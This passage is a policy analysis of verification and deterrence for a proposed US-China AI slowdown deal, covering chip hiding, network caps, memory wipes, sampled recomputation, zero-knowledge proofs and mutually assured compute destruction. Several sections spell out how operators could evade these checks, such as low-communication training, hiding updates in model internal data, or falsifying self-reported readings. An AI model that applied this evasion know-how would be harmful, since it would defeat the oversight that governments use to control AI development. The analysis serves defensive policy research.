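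A government could also begin hiding chips more than a year before a deal, because public debate and negotiations would give it plenty of warning. Starting early would help less as the world's stock grew, because the hidden chips would become a smaller share of it. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year, chips that made up 1% of the total would make up only 0.16% two years later.

One of Plan A's authors thinks the risk from covert projects looks acceptable if the deal begins a year before an Automated Coder arrives, as it does in the scenario, but much more worrying if the deal begins afterwards. A secret project would then start with AI systems that could already do much of its research. By Larsen's rule, if an open race were only a month from superintelligence when the deal began, a project with 1% of the compute could get there in about 21 months instead of 21 years.

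## Checking what a data centre is computing

Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are computing. During the six-month stop on training in *AI 2040*, American inspectors would need evidence that a Chinese data centre full of declared chips was only running finished models for customers, and China would want the same evidence from the United States. Neither country would let the other copy its models' weights or read its customers' conversations.

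The same chips can do both training and inference, so inspecting the chips alone doesn't show which one they are being used for. The methods below rely on differences in how the chips work together, what they have to keep in memory and what data they send out. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, and concludes that operators could probably evade the technical methods until research on them makes substantial progress.

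Inspectors need only slow secret training on a country's declared chips until it is slower than training on the chips the country could hide. Beyond that point, tighter checks add little. Suppose China has 8% of the world's AI compute, as Forethought estimates, and could hide another 0.75%, the AI Futures Project's median estimate. An elevenfold slowdown would make training on the declared chips as slow as training on the hidden ones. The United States, with 80%, would need a slowdown of about 107-fold if it could hide the same amount. If each country could hide only 0.1%, the figures would be 80-fold and 800-fold. The aim is therefore to slow secret training by a factor of between ten and a thousand, with little effect on customers.

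### Limiting the network

Large data centres keep their chips in racks, cabinets of tightly linked processors. A "backend" network carries the data that racks exchange during training, and a "frontend" network carries prompts and answers. The AI Futures Project would physically remove the backend. Inference could mostly continue, because a rack that holds a complete model can process a prompt without exchanging data with other racks.

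Inspectors would have to cap the frontend as well as remove the backend, because the frontend can carry perhaps one terabyte a second for each rack, compared with four on the backend. A rack that serves text sends and receives only a few megabytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second might be acceptable.

In standard training, each copy of the model works out a small change to every parameter and shares them with the other copies about once every ten seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, an update is 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. Sending it at 10^7 bytes a second would take 10^5 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, so training would be about 10,000 times slower.

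Developers can avoid most of this delay by exchanging updates only occasionally, a method that would also let many small clusters train together. The developers of the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold from four bytes per parameter. With the same compression, each update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send under the cap. The 30 steps would take five minutes, so training would be only about ten times slower. A tenfold slowdown might be enough for China's declared chips but not for America's.

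The tenfold figure is very uncertain. Covenant-72B's developers used 20 copies and did not compare the result with the same model trained in the ordinary way. A frontier data centre would need thousands of copies, and low-communication training may work worse at that scale, or it may improve. Lowering the cap to one megabyte a second would raise the slowdown to about 90-fold but would start to affect customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 megabytes a second.

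Sarbakysh and Moskvin also ran a small trial with four chips in two machines. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and video generation needed less. They then tried a low-communication training run that exchanged updates every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of at least 150 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

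These results confirm that ordinary training and inference look very different on a network. They are weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a government trying to deceive inspectors. The models were small, the monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and its software ran on the operator's own machines, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the operator could easily falsify the readings. A treaty would need separate, guarded devices, and an exception for loading an approved model, because doing so briefly breaks the limit.

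Network limits do not stop training inside a single rack or group of racks. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing data centres into "pods" with just enough memory, storage and bandwidth to run a model of an agreed maximum size. This would make it hard to train anything larger than today's frontier models, but smaller training runs could still fit in a pod.

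### The gap left by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a comparatively small amount of computing then adjusts its weights based on the results. The attempts look much like ordinary inference, so a country could run them on declared chips and adjust the weights on hidden ones, if it could get the results out and the new weights back in. Inspectors would have to limit incoming traffic as well. Such limits would be awkward for AI systems that watch video or control computers, which legitimately take in a lot of data.

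The most important gap in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trial is that they did not test reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that developers could probably work around the constraints in existing prototypes. It estimates that more aggressive measures could probably delay developers by at least a year if introduced early enough. These include wiping memory every few minutes and making operators account for more than 95% of their computing.

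A year would cover the scenario's six-month stop, but governments would need something better for the decade after it. Accounting for 95% of the computing is also hard, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and typically use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. Operators would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations, which could slow the service.

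### Wiping memory

A secret training run has to store its progress, so inspectors could make each rack regularly erase its memory and then reload only an approved model. To continue the run, the operator would have to send all the accumulated changes back in through the capped network. Each update may be small, but over a long run the updates alter nearly every parameter, and restoring them all in a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day at 10 megabytes a second. Wiping the memory more often than that would greatly strengthen the network limit, even against low-communication training.

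*Memory Wipes* describes the engineering company Amodo Design's first test of a way to prove that a machine has erased its memory, without trusting the machine. The inspector sends a random seed, from which the machine generates enough numbers to fill its entire memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The processor Amodo Design tested could perform about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in that time, so the company arranged the numbers to make recreating a missing one take at least 65,536. The machine can therefore answer in time only if it stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

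Amodo Design scaled up results from small tests to estimate that wiping an Nvidia GB200 system would take about 24 hours, almost all of it spent on the disks. One test disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160, and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. A GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk. Wiping the parts one after another would not work, because the operator could move data from one to the next.

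The wipe would also be incomplete. One reader calculated from Amodo Design's estimates that about 110 terabytes would remain unwiped across a full rack, in spare flash memory that ordinary software cannot reach. At one byte per parameter, that is enough to store more than 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Amodo Design thinks it can reduce the unwipeable memory to less than one gigabyte by using a minimal operating system, but it is not clear that this would deal with the spare flash.

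A better fix would be to keep disks out of the racks and reload approved models from a guarded store. Amodo Design estimates that a GB200 tray, one of the units in a rack, would then take about 43 minutes to wipe. Wiping once a day would take up 3% of a rack's working time, but wiping after every hour of work would leave the rack idle more than 40% of the time. Wiping every few minutes would therefore need a much faster method. One of Plan A's designers suggests that servers under the inspectors' control could fill a rack with random data over its fast backend connections, and guesses that this would take minutes, but nobody has reported testing it.

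### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors could also check the answers a data centre sends out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how this would work.

1. A device called a network tap reads all traffic in and out of a group of racks. It reduces the traffic to hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data, or a means of reproducing it.
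3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to computers in a sealed room on the site.
4. Those computers run the declared model on the recorded prompt and check that it gives the recorded answer.

The operator cannot swap in innocent-looking data afterwards, because its hash would not match. Data from a secret training run would fail the last step, because the declared model would not reproduce it.

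An inspector needs to check only a small sample of outputs to have a good chance of finding a false one. If a fraction *p* of the outputs are false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false output is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 0.1% of outputs are false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance. If 1% are false, 300 checks give the same chance. For a given fraction of false outputs, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, where 3,000 daily checks would cover one request in 5.7 million. An operator that falsified 0.1% of its outputs every day would have a 5% chance of escaping detection on any one day and a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping it three days running.

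However, 0.1% of 17 billion is still 17 million requests a day. Inspectors therefore have to limit how much data and computing each request may use, so that the false requests that go undetected cannot add up to a training run.

Exact matching is also difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya thinks operators can solve this by recording the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment in normal service.

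One commenter thought this greatly understated the work, because a single unpredictable component breaks exact matching and any software update might introduce one. Another pointed out that the AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use repeatable software in production training, with Thinking Machines reporting an overhead of only 5%. That is a good answer on overhead, but a whole fleet would still need retesting after every update. Cankaya also warns that a harmless fault can look like cheating, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how to tell faults from cheating.

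### Whose computer does the checking

If the inspector's country supplies the computers that do the recomputing, the inspector can be sure which program they run. The inspector could compare the program and the weights with an approved list, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar program is disguised training. But those computers would also receive the operator's weights and its customers' prompts, and might leak them.

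Physical isolation could reduce hidden transmissions to perhaps a kilobit a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a page describing a new training method would take less than half a minute. Plan A would make most research public, so leaked methods would matter less than under a more secretive agreement, though leaked prompts would matter just as much.

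Computers supplied by the operator would avoid the leak, but the inspector could not trust what they reported about the program. It could check only what is visible from outside, such as how much data and computing went into each answer. Under one proposal that relies on these measurements, the operator commits to a fixed model and must show that it can reproduce every answer from that model, a small input and a small amount of computing. A million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, take up about two megabytes, and training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data. Splitting the run into small steps would not help the operator hide it, because each step would need the training state left by the previous one, which for a large model is 10 to 20 terabytes. To disguise training as ordinary use, the operator would have to compress the data millions of times.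 Nobody has yet tested the proposal against a determined opponent.

Cankaya would use both sides' computers. The sealed room would contain at least three, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. Each side would get a copy of everything that left. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones they can examine, such as the fused glass fibres that split a light signal in two. This caution comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

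*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from the University of Oxford, applies the same principle to network taps and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares hardware for producing the hashes. These are tests and designs of separate parts, and nobody has yet subjected a complete system to hostile testing.

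Recomputation can reveal more than whether a data centre is training models. An inference-only data centre could still run thousands of automated AI researchers, which would be a serious problem if the agreement restricted automated AI research. Cankaya therefore wants inspectors to be able to check which model produced an answer and what people used it for. Matching a model to an approved list is straightforward, but recognising forbidden research takes judgment. An AI system inside the sealed room could read the sampled text, if it were hard enough to fool.

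### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. An operator could prove that a particular model gave a particular answer while keeping the weights hidden, and would not need the sealed room. The usual objection is that these proofs take too much computing power. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, call them "egregiously expensive" for AI and favour building checks into the hardware.

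In one experiment with tiny models, proving an output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. But the operator can prove just a random sample of tokens afterwards. If it set aside 0.1% of its compute for this, it could prove about one token in every billion, so it could expect to falsify about a billion tokens before the inspector caught it. The experimenter first thought that falsifying this many tokens would let the operator smuggle out only a few gigabytes.

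Further discussion made the method look less attractive, because an operator could also hide information in the internal data that a model produces with each token and uses for later ones. This data comes to about 30 kilobytes per token, so a billion steps would give the operator about 30 terabytes, enough for 30 uncompressed updates to a trillion-parameter model. The experimenter still considered this tolerable, but it seems so only in combination with a network limit, because compression would let many more updates fit in the same space.

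Experts told one of Plan A's designers that a proof has to cover every earlier token in the conversation, which would multiply the computation needed by another 10,000 for a conversation of typical length. The experimenter replied that the operator could publish hashes of the earlier internal data and prove only the latest step. The exchange did not settle who was right. If the experts are, the same computing budget would cover only one token in ten trillion. Bugs in proof software have also sometimes let people prove false statements.

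Cankaya's figures are far more favourable. They come from zkLLM, a system that took about 13 minutes on one chip to prove a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The example fleet spends about one chip-second on each request, so a proof takes roughly 800 times as much computation as an answer, instead of a million times. With 100 of its 200,000 chips, the fleet could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya estimates that the same guarantee would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet.

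These estimates differ partly because zkLLM uses a whole-number approximation of the model, while the million-fold experiment reproduced the chip's exact arithmetic. The approximation sometimes gives a different token, which leaves an operator some freedom to hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya treats proofs as a fallback until they improve, which seems right.

### Power meters, security chips and people

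Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use without seeing any of its data. But power use is easy to disguise. One tester asked an AI model to write a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man, and the model did this fairly well. Meters are more useful for checking that the declared work accounts for the electricity the site consumed.

Security features inside the chips could record the chips' work directly, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But researchers keep finding ways to break these features. China might also suspect an American chipmaker of helping an American data centre forge its records.

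Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology, so governments could use them soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Cost and lead time

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the initial equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Estimates for individual parts are consistent with this. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples. Inspectors would need these internal taps mainly at sites where training is allowed. Cankaya aims for a complete system to cost less than 10% of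 the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

| Method | What it limits | Likely cost | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Training across many racks | Small; a few weeks of engineers' time for a basic version | Trial on four chips |
| Memory wipes | Progress kept between wipes | 43 minutes of downtime per wipe without disks | Small tests, scaled up |
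| Recomputing a sample | Share of false outputs | Target below 10%, ideally 1% | Separate parts tested |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Share of false outputs, without revealing weights | 0.05–0.5% of chips on Cankaya's figures; possibly far more | Demonstrated on a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secrets that many people know | Little new equipment | Could start soonest |

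Time is a bigger obstacle than money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found in 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, but the scenario allows only about six months to convert data centres. Most of the development would therefore have to happen before the deal. The 2026 prototypes are real progress, but they are small, and few people have seriously tried to defeat them.

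Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. IFP, an American think tank, recommends shared test hardware, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for an independent team to attack the designs and publish its results, including failures. Independent testing may be the most urgent of these proposals, because a rival government has little reason to rely on a check that only its designers have tested.

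If companies have superhuman AI researchers during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, a deal might have to begin before any of this equipment is ready. Governments would then have to make up for weak technology with more intrusive access. Inspectors could live on site, count the chips, watch who enters and pull out the backend cables themselves. If that still left too much doubt, the two countries could switch the chips off until better checks were ready, though customers would lose the services running on them.

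## Deterring a country from breaking the agreement

Inspectors may discover that a country is breaking the agreement, but they cannot make it stop. Plan A therefore relies on the threat that the other side could destroy the cheating country's newer data centres, although it would probably lose its own in return. The threat matters because Plan A lets the world build far more chips while the deal lasts, and a race that resumed with those chips would be much faster than today's. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the scenario's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects.

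### How fast a renewed race would be

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calculates the compute overhang, the extra computing power built up during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has the world's AI compute growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034. Three years at the first rate multiply the stock by about 100 by the start of 2033. Another year at that rate and six at the slower rate multiply it by roughly another 100 by 2040, though this second factor could be anywhere from 20 to 300, depending on the slower rate.

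The project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so it makes the explosion about 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase is four factors of ten, so it makes the explosion about 5^4 = 625 times as fast. In general, if compute grows *C*-fold, an explosion that would have taken time *T* takes about *T* / 5^(log₁₀ *C*).

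| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

All the inputs to this calculation are guesses, including Davidson's starting year. Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year means the stock of chips grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock recently tripled in a year. At that rate, it would grow 27-fold in three years, and an explosion in 2033 would take about five weeks instead of two.

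The fivefold speed-up is harder to check because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Larsen's version of the rule, which the team used to judge secret projects, uses a factor of six, with a range of 3.5 to 8. The 2040 explosion would take about two and a half days with a factor of 3.5 and about two hours with a factor of 8.

One reader of Davidson's essay objected that more chips can't speed up some research, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to find a way around nearly every such delay at once. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure, but a weaker reason to doubt an explosion lasting a few weeks. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, as a rough guess, a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month from it in 2033. Even a month would give governments very little time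 to respond.

More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips for a fast explosion as the 2030s went on, which Davidson thinks would make the pause less stable. A government that suspected any of them of secretly starting one would be tempted to start its own first, since waiting could mean defeat within days.

How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A would supply the missing chips, and a collapse of the deal could leave the world in far more danger than if governments had done nothing. People who doubt that AI research can accelerate itself today therefore have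 more reason than most to worry about this part of the plan.

### Putting each country's chips within reach of the other

To deter violations, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each country would be able to disable or destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about two ways to do this, and he would use both.

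Engineers could design the new chips in the United States and China to run only while they kept receiving codes from the other country. Either government could then shut down the other's chips by withholding the codes, without hurting anyone. But politicians might suspect that the other side had found a way to run its chips without them.

The cruder method is to build each country's data centres where the other's troops can reach them. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips first, so neither country would end up with them. If the American data centres were in Northern Virginia instead, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy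 them. Kokotajlo concedes that seizing sites abroad could also lead to a world war, but thinks missile strikes would be much more likely to.

The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might agree in return for money, being able to see what the data centres were doing, or ownership of some of them. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good enough. Kokotajlo would happily choose another country. He is more concerned that a host could also destroy the data centres, and thinks arguments over who should have that power could plausibly prevent a good deal.

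Davidson explains that each country would also keep a reserve of chips that its rival could not reach, equal to what it had before the deal. If both sides carried out their threats in 2040, only these reserves would remain, about one ten-thousandth of the world's compute. A race would then be roughly as fast as it would have been in 2030, except that everyone would have better algorithms.

MACD has a predecessor in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under that scheme, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. The paper recommends that countries move data centres to remote places, be more open about their projects, and set out escalation ladders (series of responses from mild to severe). Mowshowitz regards MACD as a version of this idea. The main difference is that under Mutual Assured AI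 Malfunction, rivals would attack a project that its owner is trying to protect, whereas under Plan A both countries would make their data centres easy to disable from the start.

### Detecting a breach in time

If the United States took three days to notice a breach in 2033, the country that broke the agreement would already be a fifth of the way through a two-week intelligence explosion. With the same delay in 2040, the explosion would already be over, according to Davidson's figures.

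According to Davidson, a country determined to cheat would undermine the inspection equipment, start an intelligence explosion in secret, and keep copying its new models and discoveries to a safe place. Meanwhile, it would prepare to defend its own data centres and to strike its rival's as soon as anyone noticed the cheating. Even if the rival then destroyed every chip in the cheating country's data centres, that country would still have the copied models and a large head start in the race to rebuild.

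The cheating country could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. He admits this is tricky, because the people who maintain the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency, in which everyone could read research records as the work happened. With monthly audits, by contrast, a company could do what it wanted unobserved between visits. Transparency should work well against a company that pursues dangerous research openly and hopes nobody will object. It works less well against a government that falsifies the records, which is the case Davidson has in mind. To catch that, inspectors would need network monitors and other checks that could alert them within hours, and engineers have so far tested only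 small or partial versions of these.

### Destroying the compute in time

A country that had planned its cheating in advance might have secretly disabled the locks on its chips. It might also fly in troops to defend its data centres, or disrupt its rival's armed forces before they could attack. As a precaution, Davidson suggests keeping each country's military out of the region where its own data centres are. American forces, for example, would have to stay away from Mongolia and its surroundings.

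Withholding codes would be much faster than sending troops, if the locks still worked. A chip that needed a new code every hour would stop within an hour of receiving its last one. But with such a short interval, an ordinary communications failure could shut down much of a country's economy.

Speed becomes harder to guarantee when more than two powers could start an intelligence explosion. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could destroy only some of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Davidson worries that China and Europe might instead carry out an intelligence explosion together, which the United States could not stop. In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040, so this is a realistic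 problem.

Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because by the late 2030s a country that broke the agreement would have chip factories and perhaps billions of robots, and could use them to build new data centres quickly. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy. By then these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

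### Choosing to destroy it

Davidson's greatest concern is how to deter a country from breaking the agreement. If the United States broke the deal and China found out in time, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Kokotajlo describes another possibility, in which other countries protest but let the cheating continue.

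| China's choice | Economic cost to China | China's chance of winning the race | Danger from misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy American compute | Most of its new economy | Low, with a tenth as much compute as the US | Lower, because the race slows down |
| Join the race | None at first | Better, with over half as much compute as the US | Very high |
| Protest only | None at first | None | High |

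Destruction is the better choice only in the last column. A government that cared mainly about its economy or about beating the United States would join the race. The threat is believable only if China's leaders fear misaligned AI so much that they would accept ruin to prevent an intelligence explosion, and American leaders know this.

Let *D* be the harm from destroying the data centres, *L* the harm from a catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which destruction reduces the chance of one. Destruction is worthwhile if *d* × *L* is greater than *D*. If China's leaders consider a catastrophe 20 times as bad as losing their AI economy, they should act only if this lowers the risk by more than 5 percentage points. Kokotajlo expects *D* to grow as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. Leaders would therefore need stronger evidence of danger each year, while an intelligence explosion would leave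 them less time to gather it.

Nuclear deterrence works differently. Fear of Russian retaliation keeps the United States from launching missiles at Russia. Under MACD, destroying data centres is supposed to punish a breach, but it also invites retaliation. The same fear would therefore discourage China from punishing an American breach, which Davidson calls the opposite of what Plan A needs. A country under nuclear attack also has little left to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement still has its whole economy to lose.

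Kokotajlo points to another difference, which makes cheating less attractive. In the interview highlights that Rodriguez and Cox published, he says that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers. A president could also use superintelligence to end democracy at home, which is hard to do with a nuclear arsenal. A country might therefore keep to the deal for its own safety, even if it expected no punishment. MACD is still needed to restrain leaders who don't believe in these dangers, since those who do are unlikely to cheat anyway.

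### What the authors reply

Kokotajlo agrees that the destruction would cause huge losses and says this is deliberate, because if the losses were small, governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a country to use the threat only against something it fears even more, such as a rival's attempt to seize control of the world, and to settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

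In the scenario, one such dispute begins in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning on the job. Such systems would be valuable, but they would undermine safety checks done before a model's release. China's regulators approve of the research, while America's are alarmed, though probably not enough to wreck the world economy to stop it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

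Kokotajlo also describes a case in which the threat fails. Several years into the deal, a new president strongly favours AI, and researchers have made some real progress on alignment. American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely, and start letting AI systems improve themselves. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably turn out well, and they may be "too chicken" to destroy the data centres, so the United States goes ahead.

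He still prefers this to the present situation, because governments and scientists would have had years to study the systems, and other countries would have acted if they thought the danger was extreme. But a government that thought the risk was high might still hold back because it could not bear the consequences of acting. The explosion would also be much faster than without a deal, and the extra years of research would have to make up for that.

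*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* similarly argues that a race after Plan A would be easier to manage because countries would have the machinery to slow down. That is true only while governments are willing to use that machinery. Presidents change, public support for a pause may fade, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

Davidson suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval as soon as they detect a violation. Governments could do this as the overhang grew. A country that cheated could then no longer count on its rival's leaders being too afraid to strike. But a mistaken strike would destroy much of the world economy. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be nearly 10%. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with an enormous military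 decision years before they do so in the scenario.

### An unclear trigger

The critic 1a3orn, in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that anyone could define a violation clearly enough for MACD to work. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile attack, and Russia and the United States each know that the other knows this. 1a3orn argues that an intelligence explosion would have no comparably clear sign. It would be as if the only evidence of a nuclear launch were a panel of experts, known for disagreeing with each other, concluding that somebody might have launched something.

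This is also a serious problem for Davidson's automatic trigger, because its designers would have to write down a rule that the experts could not agree on. They could reduce the damage from mistakes by automating only the withholding of the codes that chips need to run. Unlike bombed data centres, the stopped chips could start again once investigators had ruled out a breach. But a less destructive and more reversible punishment would also be easier to misuse, which is what Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

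1a3orn thinks governments might misuse even the costly version. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Chinese leaders might decide to destroy everyone's chips because China would lose less. They might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy the chips for no good reason. Both governments would then have to worry about losing their data centres even if neither cheated.

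Vitalik Buterin, quoted by Mowshowitz, is more favourable. Two to five powers could start a "global compute winter", but none of them could cut off its enemies and exempt itself, which he considers a big improvement on controls that let a few powers choose whom to disconnect. This does limit abuse, but as 1a3orn points out, losing the same number of chips can hurt one country much more than another.

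1a3orn also objects that Plan A has no settled procedure for disputes that fall short of destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that open research and MACD would still improve on the status quo, even if governments had to improvise the rest. An escalation ladder like the one Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would fill part of this gap. For instance, a government could withhold codes from one data centre for a week before threatening all of them.

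### China's position after a collapse

The United States would have a much smaller share of the world's compute under Plan A than before it. These are the figures that Davidson gives:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, and in the reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The fivefold rule gives a rough idea of how this would affect a race. Suppose the United States would have needed a year to reach superintelligence with the chips it had before the deal. China, with a tenth as many, would have needed five years. If the deal collapsed in 2040 and neither country destroyed the other's compute, the United States would need about 25 hours and China about 37, so China could win by starting half a day earlier. If both countries destroyed each other's new compute, the United States would again be five times as fast.

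If the United States caught China cheating, it would therefore have a strategic reason to carry out the threat, since it would regain its old advantage. China would lose most of the ground it had gained if it carried out the threat in response to American cheating. MACD should therefore deter China better than it deters the United States, and Chinese negotiators would presumably notice. They could ask for a larger reserve, but that would weaken America's position after a collapse.

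The size of the American advantage is also uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. With reserves in that ratio, the United States would be about three times as fast as China, rather than five times. The actual figures would depend on when the two countries signed.

Compute is only part of the balance of power. Companies would have published their algorithms for a decade, so China would have caught up with the best American methods, and Davidson thinks it would most likely have caught up in chip technology too. China would still have that knowledge after the data centres were destroyed, and its industrial strength could help it rebuild faster. Davidson finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant, and thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator.

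He does not consider this a decisive objection, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. Losing America's lead in algorithms may also matter less than it seems, since China might steal the research even without a deal. The change in compute shares is a more direct result of the plan. How much it would hurt the United States depends partly on who holds the remaining 45%, because American allies holding much of it could still outweigh China.

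Davidson would like versions of Plan A that do more to preserve the current balance. Freezing the supply of chips would do this and leave each side with much less to destroy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms, although he still prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

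## Who would decide under the agreement, and how power could be abused

Under Plan A, the United States and China could inspect each other's AI research and shut down much of each other's computing. Plan A describes these powers in detail, but it includes much less about how the two governments would settle an ordinary disagreement, or what would stop either of them from using the same equipment to watch its own citizens.

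### The dispute of 2031

The scenario's main example of a disagreement is a 2031 dispute over a Chinese company's work on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain until both countries accept a ban, leaving the details to their regulators. Because companies publish their research, rivals and nonprofits around the world soon notice the technique, and covert projects could copy it.

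More generally, the authors expect a training practice to become illegal everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn calls this half a deal because it has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute, but almost none for how governments would agree on what anyone may do with it. 1a3orn argues that treaties and constitutions are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over, while this agreement would mostly give two presidents better information for the fight. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

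The 2031 dispute ends well partly because the more cautious country also has more bargaining power. If an American company had made the discovery and China had objected, the same kind of bargaining might have let the research continue. 1a3orn has a similar worry about the Consortium as a whole. In the scenario it consistently makes sensible decisions, such as deciding that publicly released models should be bad at AI research, but having more influence doesn't make a country better at judging which research is dangerous.

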